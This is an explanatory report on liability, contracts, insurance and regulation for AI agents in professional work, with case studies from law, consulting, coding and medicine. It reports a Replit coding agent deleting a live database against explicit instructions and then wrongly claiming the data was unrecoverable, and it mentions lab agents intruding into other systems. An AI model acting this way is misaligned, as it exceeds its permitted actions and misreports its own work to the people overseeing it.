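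When a doctor follows an agent's advice and the patient is harmed, a court will ask whether she met the standard of care, meaning what a competent doctor would have done in her place. The same article describes a sepsis algorithm that might recommend fluids and an antibiotic without accounting for a patient's kidney failure, which could make the treatment fatal. Doctors can learn to watch for a fixed flaw like this, but Hennessy worries about agents that keep changing, since one that regulators clear in January may work quite differently by July. He also says there is not yet enough case law to predict how courts will divide the blame.

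Financial regulation places more of the duty on the firm than on the individual. On 7 October 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), Singapore's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports that boards and senior management are to oversee AI risks, and that firms remain accountable for AI that other companies build or run for them.

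The guidelines base controls on risk. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* explains that a system's autonomy is a factor in the risk assessment. Basic policies are enough for proofreading emails, while lending and insurance decisions call for stricter controls. Firms have until 7 October 2027 to meet the expectations on governance and risk assessment, and another year to meet those on testing, monitoring and human oversight. MAS plans to consult in 2027 on whether additional guidance is needed for AI agents.

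In July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), banks and technology companies published a more detailed proposal for agents, the Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR) framework. It covers agents that can start payments, submit trades or approve credit. Baker McKenzie (2026) describes its main feature as a checkpoint between each decision and its execution. The agent must declare its proposed action, and the system then checks that the agent has authority for it and assesses the risk.

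That checkpoint need not be a person. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* says the framework is needed because agents increasingly work faster than people can practically intervene. Software therefore handles the routine cases and can send others to a human reviewer. SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, so a bank may ignore it. But it suggests that a regulator with a strong interest in accountability does not think human approval of every payment is realistic.

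### Whether the law requires a person in the loop

Some rules require human review or oversight, while others only determine who pays after something goes wrong. Companies and commentators often say that the law requires a person in the loop, but this is true only of the first kind.

| Rule | Does a person have to approve the system's actions? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | Yes for court papers; otherwise review depends on the tool and the task | Advisory, since July 2024 |
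| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Usually not, but people have to be able to oversee the system | Law, but not yet applicable |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Sometimes, for significant decisions about individuals | In force since 2018 |
| MAS guidelines on AI risk | No general rule; oversight depends on risk | Issued, with effect from October 2027 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | No | Covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
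| California's AB 316 | No | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | No | A bill, not passed by 9 November 2026 |

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the provision people cite most often, requires providers to supply each high-risk system in a form that lets the people assigned to oversee it understand its limits, monitor its operation, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it (European Commission, *Article 14*). These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate". A separate article requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

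The oversight that *Article 14* requires is closer to monitoring than to approval before action. A bank's lending agent could decide applications by itself and still comply, provided that suitable people could follow what it was doing and intervene. The article requires prior confirmation only for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. This rule has exceptions for policing and border control.

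Article 14 also covers less professional work than people often assume. High-risk systems include many medical devices and systems that assess people's credit or screen job applicants. In legal work, they include systems that help judges research and interpret the law, but not an agent that drafts and files briefs for a private firm.

None of these duties applies yet, because an amending regulation that Cooley dates to July 2026 postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and employment, according to the National Law Review, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

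When the duties do apply, they may have little effect on inattentive reviewers. Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. If a bank gives one employee 400 loan decisions to check in a day, a warning in the provider's manual is unlikely to help her.

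Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, comes closer to requiring human involvement. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this broadly in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, holding that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Guidance from European data protection authorities adds that token human review does not take a decision outside the article, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

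But Article 22 allows solely automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result, though this review may come only after the decision. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed making the contract exception easier to use. The article protects only individuals, so it does not apply when an agent pays an invoice between two companies.

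California's AB 316 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It does not require anyone to review the AI's work. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that others were at fault. A lawyer whose agent filed a bad brief could not defend herself by saying that the agent acted alone, but she could still argue that she had taken reasonable care.

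Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, following a breach in July in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code. American hacking law generally requires intent, which is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agents were doing. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would hold operators liable if they knowingly run an agent that "recklessly causes" hacking damage, and developers liable if they had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to build in reasonable safeguards.

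The bill concerns only hacking, so most professional errors would fall outside it. A law firm might face a claim under it if the firm's agent used stray credentials to enter an opponent's files, but not if the agent cited the wrong state's law. The wording about operators also raises the old problem of legal personality, because recklessness is a state of mind and courts would have to decide whose counts. The bill's prospects are uncertain. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's support for new AI regulation as at odds with much of his party and the White House.

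So the law requires a person in the loop for some work, such as court papers and many medical decisions, but not as a general rule. Lawmakers might also have a practical reason to prefer liability to mandatory approval. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports testimony from Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation organisation METR, that the speed and volume of agents' activity often make detailed human supervision impossible. A duty to approve every action would effectively ban such agents, while liability lets the firm decide whether using them is worth the risk.

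### Making whoever delegates answerable

Artzt and deVadoss, in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, propose to base legal duties on the decision to delegate. They argue that when an organisation lets an agent act without prior human review, no person exercises judgement at the decisive step, so the law should focus on who gave the agent its authority. They want that organisation to define the agent's authority in advance and agree with its partners who is responsible for what. They also want the law to require human review above clear thresholds, with a higher standard for decisions about jobs, housing, healthcare and finance.

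This would help a client when an AI agent running her case misses a deadline. She would no longer have to show that an employee was negligent, because the firm would owe her duties once it decided to let the agent run the case. It would also place those duties on the party that chooses the agent's tools and permissions, since the firm can withhold access that a client usually can't, such as the court login.

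The deploying firm does not control everything, however. If a provider changes a model overnight and it starts misreading filing rules, a small law firm may have no way of knowing. ZwillGen describes liability as following control over the risk, so developers would answer for the model's core behaviour and operators for permissions, goals and monitoring. This is compatible with holding the firm liable to the client if the firm compensates the client first and then recovers from the provider. Whether it can recover depends largely on its contract with the provider.

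Compensating clients for errors also does not address disloyalty. A lawyer or financial adviser has to put the client's interests before her own, and ZwillGen points out that an agent can work exactly as its maker intended and still fail to do this. For example, an investment agent can harm clients without malfunctioning if it steers them into its operator's more expensive funds. Human supervision offers little protection if one adviser nominally oversees 10,000 accounts. ZwillGen suggests imposing duties of loyalty on the companies behind such agents, as American pension law already does for some firms that have discretion over a plan's assets.

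A separate American bill, the AI AGENT Act, takes a similar approach. Senator Mark Warner introduced it in July 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). According to a summary from his office (2026), an earlier discussion draft would forbid the agents it covers to benefit themselves at the user's expense. They would also have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, keep real-time records, and get the user's specific consent before passing their authority to anyone else. As summarized, the standard of care applies to the action itself, whether or not a person approved it.

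If heavier duties apply only when an agent acts without human review, a firm can escape them by paying someone to click "approve". This standard avoids that weakness. Artzt and deVadoss anticipate the problem, and would count oversight as meaningful only if the responsible party has the information, authority and time to stop or correct an action before it does harm. A court could test that against the firm's records. If one employee approved 300 payments in an hour, she had an average of 12 seconds for each, and the firm should be in the same legal position as one that let the agent pay by itself.

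## How contracts, provider policies and insurance allocate the risk

Firms, clients and AI companies can shift much of this liability among themselves by contract. Suppose an accounting firm pays suppliers for a small furniture maker. The firm builds an agent on a commercial AI model, gives it access to the client's bank account and tells it to pay any invoice that matches an order. A timber merchant mistakenly bills the furniture maker $40,000 for another customer's order. The agent wrongly matches the invoice to a similar order from the furniture maker and pays it, and the merchant goes bankrupt before anyone notices.

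### The client's claim against the firm

An accounting firm's contract with its client is usually an engagement letter, which sets out the work, the fee and often a limit on the firm's liability. If the firm promised to pay only invoices that match an order, it breaks that promise by paying one that doesn't, even if nobody was careless. If it promised only reasonable care, the client has to prove negligence.

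A limit of $25,000 would leave the client with $15,000 of the loss. The letter could also require the client to approve every payment above a certain amount, which would make the client the reviewer. Lawyers have less freedom to limit their liability, because the American Bar Association's model rules forbid them to limit it for malpractice in advance unless the client has independent legal representation.

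The AI provider's disclaimers do not protect the firm from this claim, because the client never agreed to them. The firm therefore has to compensate the client and then try to recover the money from the provider.

### What the provider owes the firm

If the firm built its agent on Claude, it would probably recover nothing from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the customer responsible for deciding where outputs need human review. Anthropic supplies the service "as is" and does not warrant that outputs are accurate, so the firm would struggle to identify a promise Anthropic had broken.

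Even if it found one, the terms limit each side's liability to the fees paid in the previous 12 months and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. A firm that had paid $6,000 could recover at most $6,000 of its $40,000. The limit also applies to claims for negligence and product liability, as far as the law allows.

Anthropic gives its customers an indemnity, a promise to cover legal claims against them, but only when a third party alleges that the service or its outputs infringe intellectual property. Google Cloud offers a similar indemnity, and its April 2026 list of covered services includes its agent platform. These indemnities would help the accounting firm if its agent copied a protected report, but not if the agent paid the wrong merchant.

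Customers must also generally indemnify Anthropic if a third party sues it over their use of Claude in breach of the usage policy, and the 12-month limit does not apply. A firm that skips a review required by the policy could therefore owe Anthropic far more than it could recover for a bad payment.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, address agents more directly. They make users responsible for the actions agents take on their behalf, including payments. Users must set limits, review the agent's actions, monitor their accounts and promptly report errors to the bank. Their oversight must be "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded these duties as new on 30 September 2026.

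In November 2026, Dickinson Wright reported that a major AI company's updated Commercial Terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The law firm did not name the company, but it was probably Meta, whose new Commercial Terms were due to take effect on 30 October. National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* describes them as placing responsibility for AI errors entirely on customers. Anthropic's terms do not contain the phrase "solely responsible", and ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms* dates them to June 2025.

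An older version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* already made customers "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs". According to the trade publication Reworked, all the major enterprise providers disclaim any guarantee of accuracy and typically limit damages to a year's fees.

### Why "reasonable care and skill" does not guarantee accuracy

The accounting firm might instead buy a finished agent from a specialist supplier. In Britain, the Supply of Goods and Services Act 1982 adds a term to such contracts requiring the supplier to use reasonable care and skill. According to a legal guide on Mondaq, this term concerns how the supplier develops the agent, not whether the agent's actions are correct. Similarly, a surgeon promises to operate competently, but not that the patient will recover.

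Suppliers often replace this term with a promise to follow "good industry practice". For agents, the guide suggests this might mean testing for hallucinations, starting with narrow tasks, logging incidents and telling users about known limitations. A supplier that does all of this has kept its promise, even if its agent gets one payment in a thousand wrong and the furniture maker's is one of them.

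Even if the supplier broke its promise, for instance by barely testing the agent, the firm would have to prove that better testing would have prevented this payment. That is difficult because an AI system may not behave the same way twice, so the firm might be unable to reproduce the error.

The firm could try to recover more than the liability limit by alleging gross negligence, an extreme lack of care. Mayer Brown's *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of an agent that is told to buy 10 chairs at $100 each but gets stuck in a loop and buys 1,000. The user might argue that the provider was grossly negligent and owes more than the limit. That argument is easier to make under a contract that exempts gross negligence from the limit, as OpenAI's older terms did. Anthropic's terms have no such written exception. A single mismatched invoice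 would also be much weaker evidence of gross negligence than an order for 1,000 chairs.

Courts may be less willing to enforce suppliers' disclaimers as agents become more autonomous. According to the guide on Mondaq, the usual clauses are workable when an agent regularly hands work back to a person. But if an agent is designed to work without those checkpoints, it is unclear whether a court would let the supplier rely on a clause that makes the customer responsible for checking. Courts are reluctant to read a contract in a way that leaves a party's main obligation almost meaningless.

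### Asking the bank for the money back

A bank is unlikely to refund a payment made by an account holder's AI agent, because the bank followed the instructions it received from the account holder's software. Several American banks have recently made this explicit. According to *Bankerna*, an article on the Swedish business news site Realtid, Wells Fargo's online banking terms treat an agent's instructions as approved by the customer from 24 November 2026. The customer is responsible even if the agent exceeds its authority. Customers who withdraw an agent's access must keep proof of this and remain liable until they have told the bank.

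JPMorgan Chase's terms prohibit third parties from logging in with a customer's credentials. A customer who gives an outside AI access anyway accepts all resulting losses. Citi's terms are similar but do not cover the bank's own AI agents. Business accounts may have different rules, and these disclaimers apply only as far as the law allows.

American law limits what companies can disclaim in some automated transactions. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's software can sometimes cancel the transaction if the software gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) points out that companies cannot remove this right by contract, and argues that it will apply to AI agents that make purchases. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* says companies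 respond with confirmation prompts, alerts and limits on the size of purchases. The rule gives companies a reason to ask a person before an agent buys something, but it protects only individuals, so the furniture company could not use it.

### When usage policies require a qualified reviewer

Providers also publish usage policies, which customers must follow to keep their access. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has the most detailed rules on professional work. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026).

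The policy covers recommendations about individuals in 11 areas, including law, medicine, finance, credit and insurance. Before anyone delivers such a recommendation as advice or uses it to implement a decision, a qualified person with the authority to change it must meaningfully review it. The reviewer needs the training or experience to evaluate the output, and a licence if the law requires one for the work. The individual concerned must also be told that AI was involved.

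| Task | Does a qualified person have to review it first? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a company's supplier | No | It does not advise or decide about an individual |
| Prepare an individual's tax return | Yes | The individual will sign or file it |
| Summarise cases for a lawyer's own research | No | It is internal work, not the final advice |
| Refuse an insurance claim, or pay part of it | Yes | It is a decision about an individual |
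| Pay an insurance claim in full | No | The decision is wholly favourable to the individual |
| Approve a personal loan | Yes | The exception for favourable decisions does not cover loans |

The policy therefore allows the accounting firm's agent to pay the $40,000 invoice without approval, but requires a qualified person to review a simple tax return. This makes sense for a policy meant to protect individuals, but it does little to protect businesses from expensive mistakes. A firm that relied on the policy alone to decide when it needs human review would miss some of its largest risks.

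The duty applies to anyone who uses Claude to produce these recommendations, including firms that build products on it. Anthropic's earlier *Usage Policy update* had limited the requirements to consumer-facing outputs and excluded dealings between businesses. A lender's internal credit-scoring tool now needs a reviewer even if the borrower never sees its output, unless the model only applies a fixed formula. Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) warns that a company with a public chatbot built on Claude may also be exposed if its users break the policy.

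Anthropic's policy sets no stricter review rule for agents than for assistants. Whether an action needs review depends on its subject, regardless of whether the system can carry it out. Users are responsible for ensuring that their agents comply with the policy. Separate rules cover machines that can injure people. For example, if a device adjusts a patient's drug dose without human approval, a qualified person must be able to watch and stop it, and something other than the model must enforce a safe limit on the dose.

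OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 similarly prohibited tailored legal or medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. They also prohibited automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas including insurance, credit and "financial activities". The second rule could cover a $40,000 payment, but the policies did not specify an amount at which a decision becomes high-stakes.

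OpenAI's service terms add rules for particular products. Doctors who use ChatGPT for Healthcare must verify its information and may not rely primarily on its output when making decisions about a patient. OpenAI offers its financial services product for information only, and users remain responsible for their decisions.

Google's generative AI policy of December 2024 prohibited automated decisions made without human supervision that materially harm people's rights in areas such as finance, law and healthcare. ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms* reports that in October 2026 Google extended its cloud service's usage restrictions, including a ban on "high-risk activities", to AI agents. Google has traditionally used this phrase for activities in which a failure could cause death, serious injury or severe damage, so the ban probably does not cover paying invoices.

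A provider can suspend a customer who breaks its policy, but it rarely sees whether a reviewer read anything before clicking "approve". Some suppliers also penalize customers financially for missing oversight. According to PromptArmor's *How Vendors Deflect Liability for AI Risk*, the software company Splunk appears to make its customers indemnify it for claims that arise because they failed to apply required human controls to its agents.

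### Whether insurance covers the payment

The accounting firm's general liability insurance would not pay for the lost $40,000, whether or not AI was involved. These policies mainly cover injuries, property damage, and wrongs such as defamation in advertising. In January 2026 Verisk, a company whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest applies to all three kinds of harm, while a narrower one applies only to defamation and advertising claims. Either could leave a firm without coverage if its chatbot defames someone, but neither affects the furniture maker's loss.

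The relevant policy is professional indemnity insurance (called errors and omissions insurance in the US), which covers claims that a firm was negligent in its professional work. If the policy does not mention AI, the insurer may have to treat the agent's payment like any other mistake by the firm. The firm would still pay the deductible, the first part of the loss.

But many of these policies exclude liability that a firm has only because it agreed to it in a contract. The client's easiest claim is that the firm broke its promise to pay only matching invoices, and the insurer may refuse to cover that claim if the firm was not negligent. The same exclusion could apply to the firm's indemnity to Anthropic. An accounting firm that guarantees its agent's accuracy to attract clients may therefore be taking on an uninsured risk.

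Some insurers go further. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has written an "absolute" exclusion for professional liability policies that applies to claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI. If the accounting firm's policy contained it, the insurer could refuse the claim even if an employee had carefully checked the payment, although such checks would make a loss less likely.

Human review can still affect coverage under a policy without such an exclusion. An insurer may ask on the application form how the firm controls payments. If the firm answers that an employee approves each one but then lets the agent make payments without approval, the insurer may have grounds to contest a claim.

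Specialist policies cover AI errors, but often with conditions. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy with underwriters at Lloyd's of London that covers legal claims when an AI system performs worse than expected. Armilla first tests the system to establish how well it should perform. If a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, the policy could pay out. But if the accounting firm's agent was expected to get one payment in a thousand wrong and still does, the $40,000 error may count as normal performance and not be covered.

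### Does carrying the loss keep people in the loop?

These contracts give firms a strong financial reason to supervise their agents. If the accounting firm has to repay the client and cannot recover the money from the provider or an insurer, it risks losing the full $40,000 when it decides how much review to buy. The firm also chooses what the agent may do. It can require approval for payments over $10,000, while the provider usually does not know what its model is paying for.

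Providers also have a reasonable argument that covering an agent's errors would raise prices. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payments a year of $40,000 each and gets 0.1% of them wrong. The expected loss is $40,000 a year, and a provider that receives $6,000 in fees would have to charge several times as much to cover it. Customers who use the same model to draft letters would have no reason to share that cost.

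Critics see the same terms as a way to sell autonomy while making users take the blame. Providers promote agents as a way to save human work, but in their terms they tell users to review what the agents do. Agents can still save work if a firm can supervise them well by checking only a sample of payments or the largest ones. But a firm cannot tell in advance how much checking OpenAI's standard of "appropriate" oversight requires. After a $40,000 loss, almost any amount of checking that missed the error will look inadequate.

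The criticism is strongest for errors that the firm cannot control. If a model update raises the agent's error rate from 0.1% to 1%, the firm's expected annual loss before review rises from $40,000 to $400,000. The provider's liability stays capped at the year's fees, so the firm bears nearly all the cost. The provider may fix the fault to protect its reputation, but that incentive is weak if customers cannot tell that the model has become worse.

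A contract can divide these risks more sensibly. The guide on Mondaq recommends that customers test an agent before committing, agree on performance measures, and seek a liability limit above the usual one year's fees. Customers should also insist on approval points for high-risk actions and refuse sole responsibility for oversight that is not technically possible. A large bank may be able to negotiate all this, but a small business using Meta's products cannot, because Meta treats continued use as acceptance of its terms. The accounting firm may have just as little bargaining power with its provider, but it can still lower the amount its agent may pay without approval.

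## Reported cases: court sanctions, agent failures and services allowed to act alone

The accounting firm's $40,000 payment was an invented example, but real errors have reached courts, newspapers and regulators. In most reported cases, a professional signed AI output without checking it. In a few, an agent did damage before anyone could review its work. Regulators have also let some services act, or plan to act, without a professional approving each case, and these services show what might replace that approval.

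### Lawyers who signed without checking

In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers for a man suing an airline over an injury used ChatGPT to find authorities against the airline's motion to dismiss. Their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the citations, the man's lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, he did so partly because they had defended the fake cases instead of correcting the record.

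Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a database of court decisions about content invented by AI, mostly false citations. It listed 1,455 decisions on 17 May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October, an average of five more a day. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries. Of these, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 by mid-October 2026.

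These counts do not show how often lawyers who use AI file false citations, because nobody knows how many filings involve AI or how many errors go unnoticed. The increase could come from wider use of AI, from judges checking more carefully, or from Charlotin hearing about more decisions. The database probably overstates the share of errors that are invented cases, since judges notice these more easily than real cases that a brief misdescribes.

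Only 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers record a professional sanction, and some decisions contain only a warning. Among the 158 that record a sum of money, which can include the other side's legal fees as well as penalties, the median is $3,000. The largest is $110,204, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal case in Oregon. The court in that case found that deleting the fake cases from a filing but keeping the statements of law they had supported did not correct it, and called this a cover-up.

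Other courts have punished evasiveness. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, fined a lawyer $2,500 in February because she had not verified an AI-drafted brief and then had not been forthcoming about it. The court said it would probably have been more lenient if she had accepted responsibility. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit fined two lawyers $2,500 each in June and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It suggested that earlier disclosure might have reduced the penalty.

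In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a federal court found that Rudy Renfer, then an assistant US attorney, had knowingly submitted a brief with fabricated quotations after failing to verify an AI draft. The court said his conduct would ordinarily justify serious sanctions, but it limited the sanction to a public reprimand because he had already suffered professional consequences.

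### False quotations from a legal research product

Lawyers need to check AI output even when it comes from a specialist legal tool. In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), the judges became suspicious when they noticed that a brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". CoCounsel is an AI product from Westlaw, one of the main legal research services. Steven Howe, the court-appointed lawyer for a man appealing his prison sentence, had asked a staff member to upload documents from the case and have CoCounsel write a first draft.

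The brief cited real authorities, but three of its quotations did not appear in them. It also stated that the court had reversed a longer sentence in an earlier case, *United States v. Washington*, when the court had upheld it. Howe spent six hours working on the draft but missed these errors. Editing can make an argument read better without testing whether its sources support it, whereas reading *Washington* would have revealed the second error.

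The court refused to pay Howe for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. A new lawyer had to file new briefs, which delayed his client's appeal. Howe had practised for 40 years without discipline, and he cooperated once the court asked him to explain. His case therefore shows better than *Mata* how an ordinary, experienced lawyer can fail to supervise an AI tool.

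In Charlotin's data, Vaquill found 117 American entries that involve lawyers and name a tool. About 57 of these mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product made for lawyers. More of these lawyers may have used ChatGPT, and most entries do not name a tool, so the counts do not establish that ChatGPT is less reliable. The next section covers trials that measured the error rates of legal tools directly.

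### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

Courts are unusually good at finding false citations because the other side has a reason to look for them, while a consultant's report usually has no opponent. In late 2024, Australia's employment department hired Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. After the department published the report in July 2025, Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited academic works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

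Deloitte issued a corrected version that October, disclosed that it had used a GPT-4o system in preparing the report, and repaid the final instalment of its fee. The department said the substance of the report and its recommendations had not changed. Rudge replied that readers could not trust recommendations based on such methods.

The department might be right about the recommendations, but a client cannot easily tell. References let a reader check a report without repeating the research, and if some are false, she has to check the rest before she can rely on any of them. Neither Deloitte nor the department caught the errors in review. Rudge found them because he knew the literature well enough to recognise that one of the books did not exist. If no such expert reads a report on a narrower subject, its errors may never be found. The shortage of similar cases in consulting is therefore weak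 evidence that consultants check their work more carefully than lawyers do.

### The database that a coding agent deleted

Howe and Deloitte could each check a draft before anyone relied on it, but Jason Lemkin had no such opportunity. Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies. In July 2025, he was building an application with an agent from Replit that writes and runs code based on customers' descriptions in ordinary language. On the ninth day, the agent deleted a live database with records on about 1,200 executives and almost as many companies.

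Lemkin had told the agent repeatedly, partly in capital letters, not to change anything without his permission. But the agent was still able to change the live database, so his instruction was the data's only protection. Requiring him to approve each command might not have saved the database either. He was using the product so that he would not have to write code, and someone in his position could easily approve a database command without realising that it would erase live records.

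After the deletion, the agent said that the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback feature anyway, and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he would have treated a reversible loss as permanent. An agent's account of its own mistake can be wrong, like any of its other outputs, which is a good reason to keep logs and backups that the agent cannot write to.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable. The company announced that it would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a mode for planning without changing code. Separation is the more dependable remedy, because an agent that works only on a copy cannot destroy the original, even if it misreads an instruction. The public account comes mostly from posts by Lemkin and Masad rather than an independent investigation, but the two agreed on the main facts.

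Even in 2026, there are few detailed public accounts of similar failures in law, finance, accounting and health care, but this is a poor reason for those professions to feel safe. If an agent pays the wrong merchant, the firm can compensate its client privately and both may prefer not to disclose the error, whereas a false citation appears in a public filing and a judge may write an opinion about it. Agent failures can also look like ordinary mistakes, so a firm that investigates a missed deadline may never mention the agent. The most publicised agent failures of 2026, which Dickinson Wright recounts, were intrusions by AI laboratories' own agents into other organisations' systems. They happened during tests and training rather than client work.

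### Eye screening without a doctor's interpretation

Some services are allowed to work without a professional checking each result. The oldest well-studied example is screening for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness and often has no early symptoms. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first device that could give a screening result for the disease without a clinician interpreting the images. Its maker, Digital Diagnostics, now sells it as LumineticsCore.

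A trained operator in an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes. If the images are good enough, the software recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another screening in 12 months. The FDA authorised the software for adults with diabetes who have no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. It screens for one disease and cannot prescribe or treat. It is not an agent under the definition in the first section, because it returns a result and leaves any action to people. It is included here because no professional reads the photographs before the patient receives the result.

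In the trial that supported the authorisation, the software missed 25 of the 198 patients who had more than mild retinopathy and wrongly flagged 65 of the 621 who did not. Flagged patients see a specialist, who can correct a false alarm, but patients whose disease the software misses are advised to return in a year, and nobody has a reason to look at their photographs in the meantime.

A specialist examining every patient might find some of those 25, but many patients never see a specialist. Wolf and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes either to AI screening at their clinic or to a referral for an eye examination. Everyone in the AI group completed the screening, compared with 22% of those who received a referral. If 100 patients had the disease, software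 that screened all of them and detected 87% of cases would find 87, while a specialist who saw only 22 of them would find at most 22. The gap is large, although the comparison is rough because the two trials studied different age groups.

Digital Diagnostics accepts liability for its software's errors and carries malpractice insurance. The American Medical Association adopted a policy in 2019 that developers of autonomous clinical AI should do both. The company can take on this risk more easily than the provider of a general-purpose model because it knows exactly what its customers use the software for and has trial data from which an insurer can estimate the number of errors. The clinic still has to take usable photographs and arrange the referral.

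### Prescription renewals in Utah

Doctronic, an American health technology company, asked to let its software authorise treatment, and patients in Utah can now use its AI system to renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains that state and federal law do not technically allow this, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

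The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, allows the system to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. The system may not start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew controlled substances. The list includes drugs that can cause harm, among them antidepressants and blood thinners such as apixaban.

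The patient proves her identity and photographs her old prescription label or pill bottle. The software then checks the details against Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. She also answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in her health. If her answers fit clinical guidelines, the software sends the renewal to her pharmacy. Otherwise, it refers her to a doctor. She can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that the renewal came from an AI system and can also refer it to a doctor.

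The agreement reduces doctors' involvement in three phases. Doctors approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every renewal after it reaches the pharmacy. They then review a sample of 5 to 10% each month. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* instead refers to the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a 10% sample in the second phase. The first discrepancy matters because 250 renewals in each class would be a much more thorough test than 250 patients in total.

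Finding no serious errors in 250 patients would be modest reassurance. By the rule for audits in the second section, it would show with 95% confidence only that the serious error rate is below about 1.2%. If one patient in a thousand received a dangerous renewal, there would be a 78% chance of seeing none among the first 250. The second phase therefore matters more for safety than its place in the plan suggests, but in that phase a doctor will see a bad renewal only after the pharmacy has received it.

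Doctors were still supervising Doctronic's system closely when it produced its early results. Fierce Healthcare reported that Doctronic remained in the first phase seven months after the launch, although headlines had described AI renewing prescriptions by itself. In the first five months, the software recommended renewal for 72% of requests. The first doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations and asked for more information about the rest. In 97% of cases, at least one of two doctors found the renewal appropriate.

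Out of every 100 requests, the software recommended about 72 renewals, including about two that neither doctor endorsed. It referred the other 28 to a doctor, and the reviewers considered about nine of these referrals too cautious. Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more requests. That would save time, but the system could then approve some requests that should be referred, so results from the cautious version would not fully apply to the adjusted one.

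All the reviewers worked for Doctronic, and the state has since begun an independent review. The Doctronic reviewers also judged each renewal from the information the software had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a recent kidney problem and the software did not ask about it, the doctor could wrongly agree with the recommendation, and high agreement between doctors and software would not reveal the error.

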